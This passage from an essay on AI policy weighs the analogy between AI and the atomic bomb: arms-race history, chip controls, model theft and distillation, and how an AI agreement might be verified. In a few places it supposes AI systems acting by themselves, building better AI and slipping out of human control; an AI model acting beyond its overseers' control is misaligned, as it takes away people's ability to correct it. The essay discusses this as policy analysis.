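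News of the request may have helped attackers, much as the absence of fission papers from American journals alerted Soviet physicists. Anyone looking for weaknesses in cryptography now knows that AI can find some that the NSA takes seriously.

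## Where AI resembles the bomb and where it does not

The historical cases give different answers to the four questions from the opening section.

| Case | Was the rival racing? | Did fear change what people built? | Could they have known better? | Would the rival have held back too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939–1945 | No | Yes, it probably brought the bomb forward by some years | Largely, from the end of 1943 | Nobody asked |
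| Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–1949 | Yes, to catch up | Yes, in the Soviet Union | Yes, Bush and Conant were nearly right | Probably not |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955 | Slowly, until Truman's announcement | Yes, on both sides | Only in part | Probably not, but it might have started later |
| Missile gap, 1957–1961 | Barely | Yes, it enlarged the American force | In part, since the Army and Navy had doubts | Unclear |

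In every case, fear changed what people built, whether or not the rival was racing. The last column is mostly guesswork, because nobody offered the rival a mutual halt. The closest thing to a test came when the United States gave up biological weapons and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme.

Practical difficulties, not an agreement, held back the rivals that were not racing. Germany was short of materials and workers (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), and the first Soviet long-range missile was cumbersome. A shortage of advanced chips may similarly restrain China, though a country can still race as fast as its shortages allow.

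### How officials misuse history

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials decided to send troops to Vietnam in 1965. Many of them compared Vietnam to Korea, where American troops had saved the South. George Ball of the State Department compared it to the French defeat there in 1954, and lost the argument. Khong found that officials tended to choose past cases that looked superficially similar to the present, and then discounted evidence that didn't fit.

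He also found that they used a past case to decide what kind of problem they faced, how much was at stake and what to do. Someone who compares AI to the bomb may likewise assume that AI is a weapon, that governments are the competitors and that somebody will win, before looking at any evidence about AI.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommended that officials separate what they know from what they presume, then list the likenesses and differences between the old case and the new one. One of their examples was the swine flu scare of 1976, when American officials had the deadly pandemic of 1918 in mind and vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

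*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists ten similarities and ten differences between AI and the bomb, but such a list doesn't show which items matter. For example, one difference is that AI can resemble human intelligence, which has no bearing on whether China is racing. Mary Hesse's requirement helps here, because under it a feature counts only if it affected how the first case turned out. The features below all bear on whether racing or restraint makes sense.

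### What could go wrong

An AI system can act by itself, whereas an atomic bomb did nothing until somebody used it. Once physicists had ruled out that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, the main danger lay in who had it, so getting it first looked like protection. The Modern War Institute argues that nuclear security is essentially a matter of controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI developers also have to control the system. The bomb posed no equivalent of the alignment problem, which is the problem of keeping an AI's goals and actions compatible with what people want.

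Kluth thinks Cold War images are useful for AI until AI starts building better AI. In 1953 Oppenheimer compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. The game theorist Thomas Schelling imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither could believably threaten to strike a match, but either might start a fire by accident. Kluth writes that once AI builds better AI, it is as if the matches were striking themselves and making new matches. He thinks the old images no longer fit then, because in all of them the players are people and the technology only does what they make it do.

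This difference favours slowing down, unless the leader would use its lead to be careful, as Aschenbrenner hopes.

Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of an AI company's head to release a new model. A launch could kill millions within half an hour, while a release does harm later, as people misuse the model. Gibbons finds the comparison useful because it draws attention to how much one person can decide. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and she sees similar concern about the heads of AI companies.

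Winning a race gives little protection against misuse. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if America doesn't win in AI, "it's game over". The "ultimate threat" he described was that somebody might use biological data to produce something ten times worse than Covid. But that person could use an American model, so the danger is a reason to limit what companies release, whichever country is ahead.

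### A product before it was a weapon

Fission also had peaceful uses, but the weapon came first. Ferguson points out that it took little more than five years to build a bomb, while the first nuclear power station did not open until 1951. Today there are about 12,300 nuclear warheads and 436 reactors, and the reactors supply less than 4 per cent of the world's energy. AI, by contrast, reached a mass market early, and more than a billion people now use it.

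Ordinary people would have lost almost nothing from a pause in bomb-making in 1945. A long pause in AI could delay new medicines and would threaten the income of some of the world's largest companies. These potential losses strengthen the case against a pause. AI's commercial value also means that its development, unlike the Manhattan Project, doesn't depend on wartime funding.

The same breadth weakens the claim that whoever is first will win. According to research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, cited by the Modern War Institute, technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread, and a country's ability to adopt them often matters more than whether it invented them.

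Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even an old and crude bomb transforms a country's position. They describe the value of AI as continuous, because it depends on how well a system performs. If they are right, a country that is a few months behind in AI loses little.

Horowitz and Kahn make an exception for superintelligence, which might give its creator a lasting advantage, but set it aside as "ambiguous and unproven". AI has advanced so much since they wrote in June 2025 that this exception now matters more than their general argument.

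Anthropic's model Mythos, which appeared in April 2026, suggests what an advantage might look like before superintelligence. According to Ferguson, it found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. He compares the period that followed to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. But that monopoly lasted four years, while Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. A lead that short is worth having, but developers have to regain it with every new model, so the race has no obvious end.

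### Companies as builders

Governments built the bomb, but companies are building AI, and some of them have also promoted the idea of a race. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

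Companies that warn about China may gain contracts, lighter regulation or investment, much as the Air Force stood to gain from its high forecasts of Soviet missiles. This incentive is a reason to check the companies' claims, but it doesn't make them wrong. Szilárd wanted money for graphite when he warned about Germany, and he was right that German research had begun.

Private ownership also makes restraint easier in one way, because the American government can restrain AI companies by passing a law, whereas in 1945 it would have had to restrain itself. LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

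The United States has so far done little of this. Ferguson reports that in March 2026 the White House urged Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. In June the president signed an order that asks some companies to submit powerful new models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. Ferguson compares the five or so leading companies to the mafia families in *The Godfather* and wants a binding agreement among them to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Such an agreement would reduce misuse, but the companies could still race to develop those models privately.

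### Chips in place of uranium

Klyman and Piliero see one fortunate similarity between the two technologies: both need scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model needs advanced chips. They estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power.

Horowitz and Kahn reply that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that its owners can keep others from getting. Smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

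The nuclear record makes this disagreement look smaller. The United States and Britain controlled most of the best uranium ore in 1945, but the Soviet Union still had a bomb four years later. Control of the ore delayed the Soviet bomb, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls on chips can also cause delay.

Supporters of racing can use a scarce input to hold a rival back, while supporters of a pause can ask inspectors to count it. According to Ferguson, Anthropic said in May 2026 that tighter controls could give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The company wanted to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

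China could also threaten the supply of AI chips in a way that Stalin could not threaten the uranium mines in the Belgian Congo. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and China claims the island. Ferguson thinks China might try to take control of the chips without an invasion, for example by insisting on its right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. That scenario is speculative, but the more a country's AI depends on Taiwan, the more its rival gains by disrupting the supply.

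Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article by Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, who describe America and China as having nearly opposite strengths and shortages. In their account, America has the best chips and models but an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of power and factories but lacks the best chips. If so, neither can easily pull far ahead, though each has a reason to hurry before the other solves its problem.

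### Tests, released models and theft

A test showed whether an atomic bomb worked, and other countries could detect it. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet Union's 1949 test. According to the Modern War Institute, there will probably be no equally clear sign of superintelligence, and people may recognise it only gradually. This makes racing riskier, because a country might not know that it had won, or that it had built something it should stop and examine.

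Up to that point, a rival's progress is easier to follow than it was in 1942, when Compton had to guess how far Germany had got. Anyone can download and test many Chinese models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated on 3 December 2026 that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. This estimate is only a rough guide because companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. It also reflects only what Chinese companies can do, and doesn't show whether their government plans a sprint.

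Gradual progress also gives warnings. The physicists had one test, three weeks before Hiroshima, while AI developers have already seen many failures, including the attack on Hugging Face. The *Foreign Affairs* essay "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy", which Minval Politika published in Russian, doubts that such incidents will turn fear into political action as Hiroshima did, because they are ambiguous and remote from most people's lives. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* prefers the analogy of a nuclear winter, because AI's harms may spread from one system to another instead of arriving all at once.

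But a catastrophe may get governments to negotiate without making them agree. Even after Hiroshima, the 1946 talks on controlling nuclear weapons failed, and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came 18 years after the bombing.

Theft may be a greater problem for AI than it was for the bomb. Even with Fuchs's description, Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* notes that models can be copied, transferred and adapted.

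Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of distillation, or training their own models on the answers of American ones. All this weakens the argument that a lead gives developers time for safety work, because racing ahead also produces what rivals copy. Hatz reports that Ord concluded from Soviet spying that the main ideas would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, and that developers therefore can't plan to leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI.

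### Rivals at peace

The Manhattan Project began in a world war, when more people died with every month of delay and nobody could negotiate with Germany. The United States and China are at peace and talk to each other. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) think that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but have plenty to discuss. Peace favours restraint but doesn't ensure it, since the United States and the Soviet Union were also at peace when attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control failed.

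Ferguson wants a détente, an easing of tension like that of the 1970s. He argues that China has reason to fear an American cyberattack because it is behind in AI, and that this risk grows the longer China waits, so it might move against Taiwan first. He thinks an agreement on AI would make both countries safer. The Soviet Union refused to discuss limits on its missiles until it had caught up, but Ferguson thinks China should want to talk now because it is behind.

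The events of 1946 are evidence against Ferguson's argument, because the Soviet Union was behind then too and rejected the American plan. Ferguson answers that Truman showed restraint, while American leaders today give China more to fear. But China would need to trust the American government before accepting a permanent limit, and a government that seems unrestrained is hard to trust. Kluth, by contrast, thinks that as long as China is slightly behind, it sees no way to slow down without losing.

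Ferguson's proposal also has a timing problem. He wants the two countries to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos, as the superpowers once tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best ones in cybersecurity. On that estimate, downloadable models would reach Mythos's level by about November, so an agreement would have to cover models that don't exist yet.

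Kluth hopes that the two countries can move to a different game, Stag Hunt. Two hunters who cooperate catch a stag and share it. A hunter who gives up on the stag gets a rabbit, and the other gets nothing. If half a stag is worth S and a rabbit is worth r, and one hunter thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is better when

p > r/S

If half a stag is worth four rabbits, a hunter should cooperate as long as the other is more than 25% likely to.

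But governments can't simply choose to play this game instead of the prisoner's dilemma. A modest amount of trust is enough only if leaders think they would gain less by winning alone than by sharing the benefits of AI, perhaps because they might lose control of it.

### Could anyone check an AI agreement?

Software is easy to hide, changes quickly and looks much the same whether its purpose is civil or military. Klyman and Piliero contrast this with nuclear energy, where a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade. An AI system that helps chemists design drugs, however, could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

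Some researchers are more hopeful. Hatz describes a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker of what worked and what failed in verifying nuclear agreements. Baker concluded that the difficulties with AI might become no greater than those inspectors have handled before, if inspectors focus on chips and researchers develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz also cites, point out that chips are physical objects from a few suppliers. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, they add, and counting chips does nothing to control a model whose weights are already public.

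How much access inspectors need depends on what an agreement limits. To enforce a limit on data centres, they could start with satellite pictures and electricity use. For a limit on training new models, they would need to know what the chips are doing. For a ban on certain uses, they would need to look at the software and perhaps at what people ask it. Access was the main obstacle to agreement in 1946, so limits on hardware are the easiest place to begin because they require the least access.

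Panda advises against designing checks around the worst case. A simple calculation shows why that might be reasonable. Suppose a country breaks an agreement with a fraction f of its declared chips, and inspectors examine n of them at random. The chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a country has used 1 per cent of its chips to break an agreement, checking 300 chips at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of catching it, however many chips it has. Inspectors therefore don't need to check every chip, provided that each check reliably shows what the chip has been doing. But the calculation covers only declared chips. To find a secret data centre, inspectors would also need records of chip sales and intelligence about large buildings. They would have to work quickly if a few months of cheating could decide the outcome.

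Panda also stresses definitions and proposes that technical experts from different countries exchange ideas about verification. Hatz cites a similar lesson from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which is that verification is easier when permitted and banned systems are easy to tell apart. An agreement on AI would first have to define what counts as a new model.

Klyman and Piliero would limit behaviour instead. They suggest requiring notice of AI accidents and large training runs, much as an American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea required each navy to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. They also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. Such rules need little inspection, so governments may accept them sooner, but governments can also easily cheat. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which Klyman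 and Piliero offer as another possible model.

Rivals could also share safety technology. The Americans shared their work on permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Hatz reports Ding's finding that such sharing becomes harder as the technology gets more complex, because each side must reveal more about its own systems. Methods for controlling AI may be hard to share for that reason.

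### Does the comparison help or mislead?

Hatz looked for what researchers had learned from comparing AI with nuclear technology. She searched academic databases and the web for works in English that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history or policy. She found 43, and sorted them into four areas:

- the early development of a powerful technology and attempts to govern it
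- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within a country

Critics often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare, but Hatz answers that many uses of the comparison don't require a close likeness. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe how the two cases differ, and they draw warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan. They also cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to argue that governments could consider equally bold ones now. Finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

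The fourth area, research on how regulators make nuclear power stations safe, supports her well because it has little to do with weapons. One proposal would require AI developers to show that certain risks are below a set limit, as nuclear operators do. That requirement would work whether or not AI resembles a bomb.

Her sample, however, favours people who used the comparison carefully, because she left out works that discussed it without examining a nuclear case in any depth. It shows how the comparison can help researchers, but not how it affects officials and company heads who use it as a slogan. The officials Khong studied also had real historical cases to consider and drew the wrong lessons from them.

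Gibbons worries about that kind of use. She argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting American policy, and that the government needs time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. Talk of a new Manhattan Project makes it harder to ask for that time, because it suggests that the main task is to build something quickly.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that people who want to copy nuclear governance overrate it. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil after they became democracies. Israel bombed Iraq's and Syria's programmes. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb badly enough and got it. The essay also says luck is one reason nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear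 torpedo at American ships.

This is a good argument against expecting a treaty to be enough on its own, but a weaker one against using a treaty as part of a larger effort, since the rules often took effect through pressure from the superpowers. Haydn Belfield has proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which only countries with adequate regulation could have powerful chips. Horowitz and Kahn would rather copy the bodies that set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. Those bodies are better models for everyday AI products, but none has had to stop a great power from building something it thought decisive.

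Hatz and the critics therefore disagree less than they seem to, because she defends the comparison as a source of ideas to examine, while they attack it as a reason to copy a policy. Officials can draw ideas from the comparison without treating it as a reason to copy a policy if they use another of Neustadt and May's suggestions, called Alexander's question. In 1976 Russell Alexander, a public health expert advising on swine flu, asked what evidence should make the government change its mind about vaccinating everyone.

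Each side of the AI debate can be tested by asking what evidence would change its mind. A supporter of racing could say what evidence about China would be reassuring enough to stop, and a supporter of slowing down could say what would justify a sprint, such as proof that Beijing was pooling its companies' chips at one guarded site. Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, would have failed this test, because in January 1944 he would not disregard the possibility of a German bomb even though he thought it unlikely.
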